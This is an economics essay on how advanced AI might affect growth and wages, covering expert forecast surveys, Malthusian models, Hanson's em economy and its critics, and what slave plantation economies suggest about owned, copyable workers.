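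Participants gave overall forecasts for the American economy, then separate forecasts for three scenarios of what AI can do by 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable at it as people are today, so the rapid scenario comes close to AGI.

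Economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance on average, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Even so, their median forecast for growth in total output was 2.5% a year for both the years to 2030 and the late 2040s. Growth had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years. The government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison are typically lower, at about 2.0% for the next few years and 1.7% for the long run.

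This table shows each group's median forecasts. Growth is the yearly average for 2045–2049. The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one at the start of 2050.

| Group | Growth, overall forecast | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Participation, overall forecast | Participation if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
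| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

According to the paper's summary, experts in general forecast growth of around 4% under rapid progress, while economists forecast 3.5%. Even at 3.5%, the economy would be 25% larger in 2050 than in the economists' overall forecast. Labour force participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025, and much of the expected fall comes from an ageing population. Comparing the rapid scenario with the slow one, Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million of the lost workers to AI.

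These would be big changes, but America has seen similar figures before. Growth averaged about 4% from 1951 to 1973, and labor force participation was last below 60% in the 1960s. Economists were much less certain about the rapid scenario than about their overall forecasts. Their typical range for growth in the late 2040s was 1% to 7%, with a 10% chance of faster growth. Even 7% is far below the 30% that counts as explosive growth.

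The economists' reasons closely match this reference class. The most common was that technologies spread slowly and unevenly, and they cited the decades that passed before electrification, cars and personal computers raised productivity substantially. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars, climate change and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey with academic partners, several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. That argument assumes that past technologies are the right comparison for AI, which is the point in dispute.

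Surveyed economists also forecast productivity gains from AI that look similar to those of the computer boom. They expected productivity growth to rise from about 1.0% a year in 2025 to 1.2% by 2030 and 1.5% by 2050. That increase of about 0.5 percentage points over 25 years is slightly smaller than the roughly 0.65 points that the spread of information technology added in the late 1990s.

The 69 economists surveyed are not a random sample of the profession. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and only about 3% completed the survey. Of the economists, 43 work on growth and technological change, 24 on AI, and just two came from the group of well-known economists. Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference. The answers predate the AI models released since February 2026, which matters more for the odds of each scenario than for forecasts that already assume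 rapid progress.

Karger and colleagues also used their survey to test why experts disagree about the long run. Most of the disagreement remained when experts imagined the same level of AI. This is evidence against the view, which they attribute to Cunningham (2025), that forecasters agree about the economics and differ mainly over how fast AI will improve. Forecasts also differed more within groups, such as economists or AI experts, than between them.

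This supports the idea that weak links and adoption are the main points in dispute, but doesn't prove it. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, but the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Two experts who imagine the same AI in 2030 may still expect very different AI 20 years later, and the method would count that as a disagreement about economics.

### When AI can do the whole job

Earlier technologies took over tasks, and workers moved to the tasks that remained. Jones gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. AI has become good at reading scans, but radiologists also advise surgeons and talk to other doctors. Jones expects the opposite for taxi drivers, because a self-driving car does nearly everything a driver does. With AGI, most workers would be in the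 same position as taxi drivers. The Effective Altruism Forum post similarly argues that people moved to mental work when machines replaced muscle, and that it isn't clear where they would go when machines replace mental work too.

Automating research distinguishes AI less clearly from earlier technologies. Jones notes that many past inventions, such as better scientific instruments, also automated part of research, and growth still didn't speed up. The historical record is therefore good evidence about AI that helps researchers, but it contains no technology that could replace them, which most models require for explosive growth.

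Adoption might also be faster. Much of the past delay came from redesigning work around a machine that did only part of it. A company could give a copyable AI worker the same instructions, software and deadlines as a new employee, with much less redesign. AI workers could also write the software and plan the reorganisation that slowed the adoption of earlier technologies. Adoption would still have to wait for power plants, safety tests and new laws, so a delay of years seems likely even for AGI, though a delay of 50 years is much harder to defend.

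The sample is biased towards steady growth because Jones's chart begins around 1870, after industrialisation had started to raise growth in the United States. American output per person has grown by an average of only 1.7% a year since 1820, which suggests that growth was slower before 1870. If the reference class also includes steam, another general-purpose technology, at least one of its members came with an acceleration in growth.

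The American record since 1870 also contains very few independent technologies, perhaps three: electricity, the engine and the computer. Transistors, personal computers and the internet all belong to one long development in computing. Even if each of the three had a 50% chance of speeding up growth, there would be a one in eight chance that none did. The record is therefore some evidence against an acceleration from the next technology, but far too little to rule one out.

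The best reply to these objections is that a forecaster could have made most of them about computers. The economist Timothy Taylor, who writes Conversable Economist, imagines someone in 1970 who learns that computing power will become 100 million times cheaper within 50 years. That person might well have predicted that most workers would become obsolete. Computers were also a new kind of machine, the first that could do a wide range of mental work and help with research, but growth stayed at 2%.

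This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that infer faster growth directly from faster chips or better test scores. The imagined forecaster would have been wrong because computers could do far less of people's work than their speed suggested. AI could also fall short in this way, and then it would belong in this class. But AGI by definition can do nearly all of people's work, so the computer's history is better evidence about whether and when AGI will arrive than about what happens afterwards.

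Jones describes "business as usual" as the worst case for growth and doesn't think it is the most likely outcome. He expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He expects the change to take decades, but he says in his slides that a change that takes 30 years can end up as large as one that takes five.

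## Would wages fall to subsistence, as in Malthus's model?

For most of history, better technology increased the population rather than living standards. Thomas Malthus explained why in 1798, a few decades before wages in Britain began to rise steadily, and some forecasters expect his model to apply to AI workers. The historical evidence supports his reasoning, but it also shows that wages took centuries to fall back after rising. AI workers could multiply much faster than human populations did because they can be copied. Whether human wages would then fall to subsistence depends mostly on which other inputs to production can also multiply.

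### The model

Gregory Clark, in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, builds the model from three assumptions:

1. People have more children when incomes are higher.
2. Fewer people die when incomes are higher.
3. Income per person falls as the population grows.

The last assumption holds because the amount of land is fixed. A farmer working fifty acres alone can let cattle roam and do little else. With a second worker, the farm can keep milk cows, and with more workers it can plough, weed and manure the land to grow grain and then vegetables. Each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before, so the harvest per worker falls.

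If income is high, births exceed deaths, the population grows and income falls. If income is very low, deaths exceed births and income recovers. The population settles where births equal deaths, and Clark calls the income at that point subsistence. It needn't mean hunger. England's population was stable around both 1400 and 1650, and a farm labourer's daily wage would buy about 18 pounds of wheat at the first date and nine pounds at the second. Two pounds a day would have kept him fit for work.

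In this model, subsistence income depends on customs and health. Fewer births, for example from late marriage, raise it. War and poor sanitation also raise it, because they leave fewer people to share the land. Clark calculates that women before 1800 had an average of 2.005 children who survived to adulthood. He concludes that the average person in the farming societies of 1800 lived no better than the hunter-gatherers of the distant past.

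Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, reach the same result with a short formula. Suppose adults spend a share s of their income y on children, and each child costs c to raise. Each adult then has sy/c children. The population is stable when that number is 1 (the model gives every child a single parent), which requires

y = c/s

Technology doesn't appear in the formula. If adults spend a third of their income on children and a child costs 10 sacks of grain, income always returns to 30 sacks. Now suppose that better farming methods have the same effect as four times as much land. If land and labour matter equally to the harvest, each worker's income doubles at first and then falls as the population grows:

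| Generation | Income per worker (sacks) | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new methods | 30 | 1 million |
| When they arrive | 60 | 1 million |
| One generation later | 42 | 2 million |
| Two | 36 | 2.8 million |
| Three | 33 | 3.4 million |
| Eventually | 30 | 4 million |

The new methods end up feeding four times as many people at the old income.

### England after the Black Death

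Economic historians can test this with the plague, because it reduced the population without changing the land or technology. Bouscasse and colleagues compare English wages and population from 1250 to 1860, using Clark's wage series for unskilled building workers. They estimate that the Black Death of 1348 cut the population by about a third, and further losses kept it low until about 1500. By 1440, the real daily wage was 161% higher than in 1270. When the population recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. Bouscasse and colleagues infer that productivity didn't grow before 1600.

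This is strong evidence that population growth lowered wages, but the evidence that higher wages increased population growth is much weaker. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling people's income raised population growth by only three to six percentage points per decade. After a plague, wages would have taken 116 years to fall halfway back to normal if the length of the working year varied, as some historians believe, and 354 years if it didn't. The 354-year figure comes from an estimate too uncertain to show that population responded to income at all. Two earlier studies put the halfway time at 107 and 431 years. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest that richer parents may have spent more on each child instead of having more children.

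Because the pull was so weak, slow but steady progress could keep wages well above subsistence. In their model, the wage eventually settles at

wage ÷ subsistence wage = e^(g ÷ (a × r))

Here g is productivity growth per decade, a is how much output depends on land, and r is how strongly population growth responds to income. For England before industry, the estimates are 0.49 for a and 0.09 for r in the version with a variable working year. With these values, productivity growth of 3% a decade doubles the long-run wage, and growth of 6% quadruples it. By 1860 steam power had made land less important, and a had fallen to 0.22. At that value, growth of 6% a decade would eventually raise wages 19-fold, even if richer families had gone on having more children.

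Long periods of prosperity, such as those in classical Greece and Rome, are compatible with Malthus's model. In *Yes*, DeLong (2023) illustrates this with a simulated economy in which technology improves by 5% a century and random plagues and good harvests change the population. In one run, living standards rise for 500 years, crash, and then barely change for another 400. DeLong adds that a taste for luxuries could keep incomes higher, because money spent on them doesn't help more children survive.

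### Comparing countries

Ashraf and Galor tested the model beyond England, across many countries. They reasoned that societies that took up farming earlier had more time to develop, and confirmed that these societies had better technology in the years 1 and 1000. If Malthus was right, the early farming societies should have had denser populations but not higher incomes.

The results for the year 1500 fit this prediction. Among the 31 countries with income estimates, a 1% longer history of farming went with 1.34% higher population density but only 0.16% higher income per person. A 1% increase in land productivity raised density by 0.58% and income by 0.04%. Neither income effect was statistically different from zero, and the results for the years 1 and 1000 were similar. To check that earlier farming caused the higher density, Ashraf and Galor also used the number of domesticable wild plant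 and animal species in each region, which is unlikely to have affected population in 1500 except through when farming began. This method gave a larger estimate of farming's effect on density.

With so few countries, the true effect of an early start on income could be as high as about 0.4%, though that is still less than a third of the estimated effect on density. A bigger problem is that the income figures come from Angus Maddison. If he assumed that people lived close to subsistence, as researchers often do, the data would have Malthus's conclusion built in. Ashraf and Galor say that Maddison denied doing this, and giving more weight to countries with better records mostly left the income effects small. The density results are more reliable because they don't depend on his income figures.

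### Copies instead of children

Robin Hanson's economy of ems (brain emulations) is a Malthusian economy in which the population responds to wages almost at once. Suppose an em accountant earns £200 a day and costs £10 a day to run. A copy would earn nearly as much, so it pays to make one. Each new accountant lowers the wage a little, and copying stops only when the wage is close to £10. In medieval England, population growth took generations to push wages down, but ems could be copied as fast as hardware became available.

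On the site Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes this part of Hanson's book. Hanson assumes that enough ems are willing to be copied and that they don't band together to limit competition. The first assumption is easy to satisfy, since copies of a few willing accountants could fill every accounting vacancy. Talented ems would no longer earn much more than others, because the best em lawyer would be as easy to copy as the worst. Pay would still vary with the cost of training. Firms would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now, because lawyers would no longer cost more.

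In the summary of *The Age of Em*, ems work most of the time, mainly in virtual reality in a few crowded cities, and most are temporary copies that disappear after finishing a short task. Hanson describes their wages as near subsistence, but how near matters a great deal to the ems. In the review *The Age of Em* (2016), Bayesian Investor asks whether Hanson means 1% or 50% above the minimum and thinks he hints at 50%.

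The formula for English wages shows why the gap would be small. If r were 100 times as large as in medieval England, productivity growth of 6% a decade would hold wages only about 1% above subsistence, instead of at four times subsistence. Keeping them at double subsistence would require productivity to grow about 36% a year. The factor of 100 is only an illustration, but the formula implies that wages stay well above running costs only while technology improves about as quickly as the workforce can expand.

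Hanson expects biological humans to do well anyway. After a conversation with him, Caplan wrote in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds* that their shared view was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots." Julian Simon was an economist who argued that growing populations become richer. Caplan accepts that wages would fall to subsistence for humans as well as robots, because a robot would be a cheap, nearly perfect substitute for a person. But people would also own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, and could live well on the income.

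### A hundred times as many workers

The accountant's wage falls because customers need only so much accounting. Hanson thinks the same would happen across the economy. In Overcoming Bias' *Roberts On Robots*, he imagines trillions of immigrants waiting offshore who would work for a dollar an hour, and argues that letting them all in would lower wages to that level. The economist Russ Roberts objected that cheap workers also raise the pay of people whose work complements theirs. A standard equation for the whole economy shows when each of them is right:

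output = A × capital^0.35 × labour^0.65

A is technology, and AI workers that can replace people count as labour, not capital. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output:

wage = 0.65 × A × (capital ÷ labour)^0.35

If the number of workers rises a hundredfold and nothing else changes, the wage is divided by 100^0.35, or about 5, because everyone shares the same factories and roads and each worker adds much less. If capital also rises tenfold, the wage falls to 45% of its old level. If capital rises a hundredfold too, each worker has as much equipment as before and the wage doesn't change.

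Now suppose that 5% of income goes to the owners of land, whose supply is fixed, so capital's exponent falls to 0.30. When workers and capital both rise a hundredfold, the wage is divided by 100^0.05, or about 1.26, which is a fall of about a fifth. Technology would have to improve by about a quarter to restore it.

The result therefore depends heavily on the size of the fixed share. The table assumes that all other inputs grow in the same proportion and that technology doesn't change. The last column shows how many times larger the workforce would have to become for the wage to fall from 20 times subsistence to subsistence.

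| Share of income going to inputs that don't grow | Wage after a hundredfold rise in workers | Rise in workers that cuts the wage to subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (land today, as an illustration) | 79% of its old level | 10^26 times |
| 20% | 40% | 3.2 million times |
| 35% (all capital, if it doesn't grow) | 20% | 5,200 times |
| 54% (land in England before industry) | 8% | 260 times |

On these numbers, land alone couldn't push a good wage down to subsistence on any realistic timescale if land's share stayed at 5%. But the equation assumes a fixed share. If land or energy is a weak link, its share would rise as everything else became plentiful, and the economy would move down the table. The table's third row is more worrying in the short run. Once AI workers were as numerous as human ones, their number would grow 5,200-fold in less than six years if it kept rising 4.6-fold a year, the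 recent rate for AI agents. Factories, roads and power lines would have to keep up with that growth.

Philip Trammell argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that wages reliably fall if AI is a nearly perfect substitute for people and doubling both workers and machines less than doubles output, usually because natural resources are limited. If output doubles exactly and people still complement machines even slightly, wages rise in the simplest version of his model. He thinks exact doubling is a reasonable approximation today because only a small share of output pays for natural resources.

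Trammell also answers the common objection that nobody will pay a decent wage if a robot can do the same job for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If robots could turn that much electricity into a day's valuable work, demand would raise its price until employers paid about as much for it as a worker used to earn. The price would stay low only if the robots' output had become less valuable, which happens when the robots crowd some limited resource.

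Wages can fall even without a fixed factor, because owners can move their capital. Trammell considers an economy with two kinds of production: machines working alone and people using machines. As the lone machines improve, owners shift capital to them from the equipment people use. If the exponent on capital in human production is 0.35, each doubling in the productivity of lone machines cuts the wage by about 31%. To hold wages steady, the technology that helps human workers would have to improve a little more than half as fast as the lone machines. Trammell thinks economists often miss this because their models treat all capital as alike.

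### Barnett's forecast

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, applied this reasoning to human wages. Barnett estimated about a one in three chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what a person needs to survive, and about a two in three chance that they will within a century.

Barnett thinks wages could crash if AI workers multiply faster than the equipment they use. The world's computing power has doubled every few years, but doubling America's railway network would take far longer. He accepts that AI could also build equipment faster and invent better technology, so wages might rise for many years after AGI arrives.

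He argues that invention must slow down in the long run. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology nears its physical limits, more workers and machines will share the same land and energy, and wages will fall as they did before industrialization. In a human economy, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because starvation reduces the number of workers. But if AI workers need less energy than a person for the same work, the wage can settle below the cost of food. Land that could grow food might also be worth more as a site for computers, which would make food more expensive.

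The long-run argument is hard to dispute given its assumptions, although it could take thousands of years to matter. The forecast of a one-in-three chance within 20 years requires a faster mechanism, such as a lasting shortage of equipment, a scarce resource whose share of income rises steeply, or owners shifting capital from people to machines. Barnett says the conditions in his essay are almost exactly the ones Trammell lists. He and Trammell differ mainly on how likely those conditions are.

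### Tabarrok's reply

In *What about the horses*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that human labour will keep its value. He points out that people have automated almost all the work of 1800, but labour's share of income has stayed at roughly 50–60%. He attributes this to investment and new tasks, which also helped to end Engels' pause, and to cheaper goods, which left people with more money to spend on other things that workers made.

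Tabarrok notes that over the past three centuries, population growth, cities and better transport put the average worker in competition with tens or hundreds of millions of other people, many of them better at every task. Less skilled workers remained employable, and their incomes rose. He credits comparative advantage, since talented people have limited time.

The record supports him up to a point. Labour's share has varied more than he suggests, as Robert Allen's figures for early industrial Britain show, but pay rose while the workforce grew enormously. In the equation, this is the case where capital and technology keep pace with the number of workers. Investors could keep up because human populations grow slowly, so the record is less informative about a workforce that grows several-fold in a year.

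Barnett replies that comparative advantage shows only that both sides gain from trade, not how much a person will earn. Someone who produces £5 of value a day still has a comparative advantage in something, but can't pay for food. Tabarrok concedes this, calling his own argument plausible and supported by history, but not a mathematical proof.

The disagreement then depends on whether AI will be a close substitute for people in everything. Tabarrok thinks it won't be, partly because people will own the AI and spend much of the income on things that other people do. Computers beat every chess grandmaster, but professional players still have jobs. If customers care that a person does the work, copying an AI doesn't add to the supply, and human labour becomes the scarce input. The wages of performers, nurses or teachers could then rise with the incomes of AI's owners, much as the price of anything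 in fixed supply would. This could happen even if AI did nearly all work, but the few remaining kinds of jobs would have to employ a great many people.

### The computing power a worker saves

In Restrepo's model, AI can do every job, and a person's wage settles at the value of the computing power she saves:

wage = value of a unit of computing power × units needed to copy her work

If it takes 100 units of computing power to do a carpenter's daily work, and each unit could earn £2 in its next best use, the carpenter earns £200 a day. People specialise in whatever work would take the most computing power to copy. Jobs that AI could do but doesn't, such as some live performance, pay less than this formula gives, because if they paid more, someone would automate them.

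Better algorithms don't necessarily lower wages. If AI needs half as much computing power for every task, each unit of computing power produces twice as much, and the two effects on wages cancel out. A carpenter's wage falls if carpentry becomes easier for AI to copy while other work stays as hard as before. Good pay would therefore depend less on how useful a job is than on how much computing power AI needs to do it.

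Hanson also ties human wages to the cost of an AI that does the same work, but he expects that cost to fall with the price of hardware. In Restrepo's model, computing power keeps its value because doubling it always roughly doubles output. People can therefore still earn good wages alongside many AI workers in Restrepo's model, but not in Hanson's forecast.

Labour's share of income falls towards zero in either case. In Restrepo's model, it can't exceed the computing power needed to copy everyone's work, divided by the sum of that amount and all the computing power in the economy. One of the lower estimates he cites for the human brain is 10^16 calculations a second. At that rate, copying eight billion people would take about 8 × 10^25, far more than today's total computing power, which he puts at 10^21. If the total reached 10^28, labour's share would be below 1%. Restrepo cites estimates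 that it could eventually reach 10^54.

He also proves that total wages end up no lower than before AGI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced goods exactly as before, they would earn their old wages. If the economy is efficient, the move can't raise total output, so they must already have been producing, and earning, at least that much outside the zone. The proof covers workers as a group, so some can still lose a great deal. Their losses would be gradual if a shortage of computing power slows automation, and sudden if computing power is plentiful and each job disappears as soon as someone finds an algorithm for it.

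The proof assumes that only computing power and human skill are scarce. If the zone also needs land, it has to outbid the AI economy for it, and the workers there may be worse off than they used to be. Restrepo replies that AI would help to expand the supply of energy and other scarce inputs. He also shows that even if it didn't, the sum of wages and income from land would still rise. He finds this reassuring because "we own these other factors just as we own labor," but many people own no land.

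### Who owns what stays scarce

The example with 5% of income going to land shows how much ownership matters. Suppose output per person is 100 to begin with, and then the number of workers rises a hundredfold through copying, along with capital. Technology stays the same, and the population doesn't grow:

| Income per person, by source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person's own wage | 65 | 52 |
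| Wages of AI workers, including their running costs | 0 | 5,111 |
| Capital | 30 | 2,383 |
| Land | 5 | 397 |

Someone who lives only on wages is a fifth poorer. The income of someone with an average holding of land and no other property has risen from 70 to 449. After running costs, almost all the rest goes to the owners of machines and AI workers. Average income has risen nearly 80-fold, and whether wage earners share in the gain depends on property and taxes.

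Caplan thinks this makes worries about human wages misplaced. On Econlib (2016), he asks whether it makes sense to pity General Motors' main shareholders because they don't assemble cars themselves. In ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism*, Matt Yglesias drew the opposite lesson. He rephrased the slogan as Simon for capital and Malthus for labour, which he says was Karl Marx's forecast, and argued that society should own the machines. Caplan's comparison works for people who own shares, but people who have only their labour are in the same position as the robots, and their subsistence costs more.

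Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income from the gains, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the returns. Trammell expects most people to live eventually on redistribution or on investments, even if those investments started small. He thinks AI could make redistribution easier, because one reason governments limit taxes on high earners is to avoid discouraging work, and that concern wouldn't apply to robots. Barnett also stresses that his forecast is about wages, and that people could live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

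All these arrangements require people to keep their property, or the political power to tax property owners. Hanson says only that biological humans could own most of the em world "for a while". Most of his ems think much faster than people, so the laws protecting human property would have to last for what ems would experience as a very long time.

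## What do slave plantation economies show?

If AI workers earn more than they cost to run, the surplus goes to whoever owns them. Slave economies are the main historical record of what happens when people own workers, put prices on them, borrow against them and invest in more of them. The best-documented case is the American South before the Civil War, where plantations grew cotton, tobacco, sugar and rice for sale. It is useful evidence about who receives the income from owned workers and how their owners use political power, but a poor guide to growth or to what happens when anyone can copy a worker.

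About four million people lived in slavery in the United States in 1860, 13% of the population. Owners forced them to work under threat of violence and could sell them away from their families. These harms belong in an economic assessment as well as a moral one, and including them changes the answer to the old question of whether plantations were efficient.

### Would owners enslave ems?

Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson argued about this history in 2016, after Hanson published his book on ems, which are copies of human minds and so might want to be free. On Bet On It, Caplan predicted that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves "with little human personality." He expected that most people would not see ems as human and that the law would follow public feeling. The people making the first copies would then decide how to treat them, and would choose docile brains to copy.

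Caplan also thinks copying would remove the main selfish reason for treating workers well. An ordinary employer often can't tell whether a worker is slow or slacking, so offering rewards is profitable. The owner of an em could run a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, see what they achieve, and then threaten every other copy with pain if it did worse. On Econlib, Caplan added that docile workers are more profitable because owners don't have to spend resources frightening them. Slaveholders sent rebellious people to "breakers" for the same reason. He doubts that ems would be conscious, and if they aren't, he considers this arrangement a great outcome for humans.

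Hanson read some of the literature on slavery and replied in Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*. He describes four arrangements that give workers increasing control over their lives:

- **Full control:** the owner dictates the work and punishes often, as on cotton plantations and in mines.
- **Mixed control:** the worker decides many details and keeps some of the income, as skilled and domestic slaves sometimes did.
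- **Debt:** the worker owes a fixed sum or a share of earnings but otherwise chooses where to live and work.
- **Ransom:** the worker, or people close to the worker, buy back all the owner's rights.

Full control of workers is profitable when the work is simple and the owner can easily see how hard they are trying. Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex, so he thinks fear would damage the motivation they require. An owner would then earn about as much from ems' debts as from enslaving them. He also notes that the first scans would destroy the original brain, so volunteers would want assurances about how their copies would be treated. But he accepts that if slavery were legal, copies of a single enslaved em could fill every job in which full control was more efficient.

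Caplan's strongest historical example is the nuclear scientists who did difficult work under Soviet coercion. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson objects that slave labour in the Soviet Union was normally unproductive. Hanson also argued that enslaved people were usually a minority, but he seriously understated their share of the American South's population as about 10%. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economist Bradley Hansen (2016) corrected this to between 25% in Tennessee and 57% in South Carolina. Hanson had also suggested that poor credit markets might explain why owners didn't let people buy their freedom with loans. Bradley Hansen replied that historians have documented well-developed credit markets for buying slaves.

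The correction doesn't affect Hanson's argument about complex jobs, because most enslaved Southerners worked in the fields. But it weakens the impression that slavery stays marginal, because owners enslaved most of the population where the crop suited forced labour and the law supported it.

### Threats and rewards

The historical evidence mostly supports Hanson on how owners got people to do skilled work. *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire* (Temin 2001) gives the example of an enslaved farm manager. If the harvest fails, the owner can't tell whether the manager was lazy or unlucky. Beating him makes him resentful, and he is then likely to let the farm do badly and blame luck. If he shares in good results, he has a reason to produce them. Threats work much better on field hands, because an owner can watch them directly and punish them at once.

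According to Temin, Roman owners relied more on rewards, above all the prospect of freedom. They often freed enslaved people who worked hard, especially skilled and literate people in cities, and Roman society largely accepted those they freed. Enslaved Romans therefore had a reason to learn, and they worked in a wide range of jobs. Temin calls this an open system and contrasts it with the closed American one, in which few people gained freedom and white society didn't accept those who did. His evidence is sparse, and he acknowledges that life was harsher on Roman farms than in the cities.

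American owners also gave skilled workers more freedom. In Southern towns, some craftsmen found their own employers, lived apart from their owners and handed over a fixed sum or a share of their pay. Frederick Douglass, later a leading abolitionist, worked in the Maryland shipyards and earned as much as nine dollars a week. His owner took the money every Saturday and, when Douglass had made six dollars, sometimes gave him back six cents "to encourage" him. James Henry Hammond, a leading slaveholder in South Carolina, complained that a slave who becomes a mechanic "is more than half-freed."

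These cases are more informative about ems than about AI. Roman and American owners needed rewards because they couldn't choose what the people they enslaved wanted. Developers try to train AI systems to do what users ask, and the owner of a system that reliably did so wouldn't need to punish it or promise it freedom. The history of slavery can't show whether training can produce such a system.

### What a copyable worker would sell for

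Slaveholders priced people by the income they expected from them. Hummel explains in the survey *U.S. Slavery and Economic Thought* that a person's price approached the value of their expected lifetime output, minus the cost of upkeep and management, discounted at the usual interest rate. By the mid-1850s, a field hand in his prime sold for $1,200 or more. A skilled blacksmith cost 55% more, and buyers paid up to 65% less for someone disabled or "unreliable". Owners earned 8–10% a year on the purchase price, about the same as on other American investments.

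Suppose a worker produces goods worth 100 a year and costs 20 a year to keep, which leaves the owner 80. If that income lasts forever, a buyer who can earn 10% elsewhere will pay up to 800 for the worker, because 80 is 10% of 800. If the worker has only 20 productive years, the most the buyer will pay falls to about 680.

Now suppose that anyone can make an identical worker for 50. The first copies each earn their owners 80 a year, so owners keep making more. Each additional worker then adds less, because the goods become cheaper or because more workers share the same land and machines. Owners stop when an additional worker produces only 25 a year, which covers 20 for upkeep and 5 for interest on the 50. Competition has cut the owner's surplus per worker from 80 a year to 5, and the price of a worker from 800 to 50. If copies wore out after five years, the surplus would settle at about 13,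 because it would also have to cover replacing them.

The other 75 a year goes to customers if the price of the goods fell, or to the owners of scarce inputs such as land, chips or energy if the workers crowded those inputs. The owner of the original worker can keep more only by stopping others from copying it. A company with the only AI system that can do a job could limit the number of copies and continue to earn close to 80 on each one.

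The South never came close to this kind of competition, because people have few children and take many years to raise them, and the US had banned slave imports. The average price of an enslaved person rose from $377 in 1850 to $778 in 1860 as demand for cotton grew. Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, estimate that owners kept about $30 a year per person, counting children and the old. At 7% interest, that income was worth only about $430. Hornbeck and Logan explain the rest of the price partly by buyers' expectation that prices would go on rising as cotton spread west. That expectation was reasonable only because nobody could quickly increase the number of workers.

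### When does bondage pay?

In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), the economist Evsey Domar uses the balance between land and labour to explain why bondage appears in some places and not others. He begins with a country where good land is free to anyone. A worker there won't accept a wage below what he could earn on his own farm, so a landowner who hires him has nothing left over. Domar concludes that free land, free farm workers and a class of landowners who don't work can't all exist together. A government that wants to support such a class has to stop the workers from leaving.

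Domar's main case is Russia. From the late 1400s, Moscow fought long wars and paid its soldiers with land, which was worthless without peasants to farm it. Moscow's conquests along the Volga, which began in 1552, then gave peasants better land to move to. Landowners competed fiercely for the peasants who stayed, and over the century after 1550 the government turned free peasants into serfs by gradually taking away their right to move.

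Owning workers loses its value if the population grows until wages reach subsistence. Suppose a free worker produces 120 a year, and an enslaved worker, who has less incentive, produces 100 and costs 20 to keep. When land is plentiful, the free worker earns 90, so an employer who switched to free labour would pay 70 more for 20 more output. If population growth pushes the free wage down to 25, the employer would pay only 5 more for the same extra output, so free workers become more profitable. Domar writes that owning human beings then "becomes pointless", and the income goes to whoever owns the land.

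Domar acknowledges that politics can override economics. After the Black Death, labour in England was as scarce as his hypothesis requires, but serfdom didn't return. He suggests that the landowners who had lost the most peasants wanted peasants to be free to move, so landowners couldn't unite behind new restrictions. He also thinks slavery can linger because it brings prestige, or because a slave is more reliable than a hired man. Klein and Ogilvie later tested his hypothesis on serfdom in Bohemia and found that economic conditions helped shape it, alongside politics.

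Domar's reasoning also applies to the dispute between Caplan and Hanson. Ems that earn far more than their running costs are worth enslaving, because an owner can keep the difference. Once copying has pushed their wages down close to those costs, an owner gains little. A commenter on Hanson's post calculated that if ems earned only 0.1% above subsistence, an owner who spent 0.1% of their running costs on monitoring them would make nothing. Caplan's prediction therefore fits the early years of an em economy better than the later ones. This distinction may matter less to the ems themselves, since the early years would shape the laws, and even a free em on subsistence wages would have few choices.

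### Were plantations efficient?

Adam Smith thought slave labour was the most expensive kind, because people who can't keep what they earn have no reason to work well. He believed that owners kept slaves partly because they enjoyed dominating others. After Alfred Conrad and John Meyer showed in 1958 that slaveholders made ordinary business returns, economists largely abandoned the view that slavery was unprofitable. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman went much further in *Time on the Cross* (1974). They claimed that plantations were 40% more efficient than free farms in the North, that owners relied on force less than historians had thought, and that enslaved people lived about as well materially as free workers in Northern cities.

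Critics attacked each of these claims. The economist Stefano Fenoaltea pointed out a logical flaw in Fogel and Engerman's first explanation, that planters motivated enslaved people with rewards. Employers of free workers can offer rewards too, so rewards can't explain why plantations would produce more. Force was the only extra tool a slaveholder had. Fogel and Engerman later emphasized gang labour instead, in which overseers drove groups of people through the fields at a set pace. By their account, a person working in a gang did in about 35 minutes what a free farmer did in an hour.

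Many economists now accept that plantations produced more cotton because owners forced people to work harder. But a business such as piracy can be profitable without benefiting the economy. Hummel describes forced labour as a tax on rest, since it makes people do work whose output is worth less than the rest and comfort they lose. Fogel and Engerman's figures for the value of that loss imply that the South was $74 million worse off in 1850, about 10% of its income, even after counting the planters' gains.

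Hornbeck and Logan build on this point. An owner in 1860 paid about $60 a year for a person's labour, half for food and other upkeep and half for the yearly cost of buying the person. In their model, owners use more enslaved workers until the last one adds $60 of output. If the work costs the enslaved person more than $60, the difference is a loss to the economy that no one's accounts include. Emancipation removes that loss, so the gain per person is the cost to the enslaved person minus $60.

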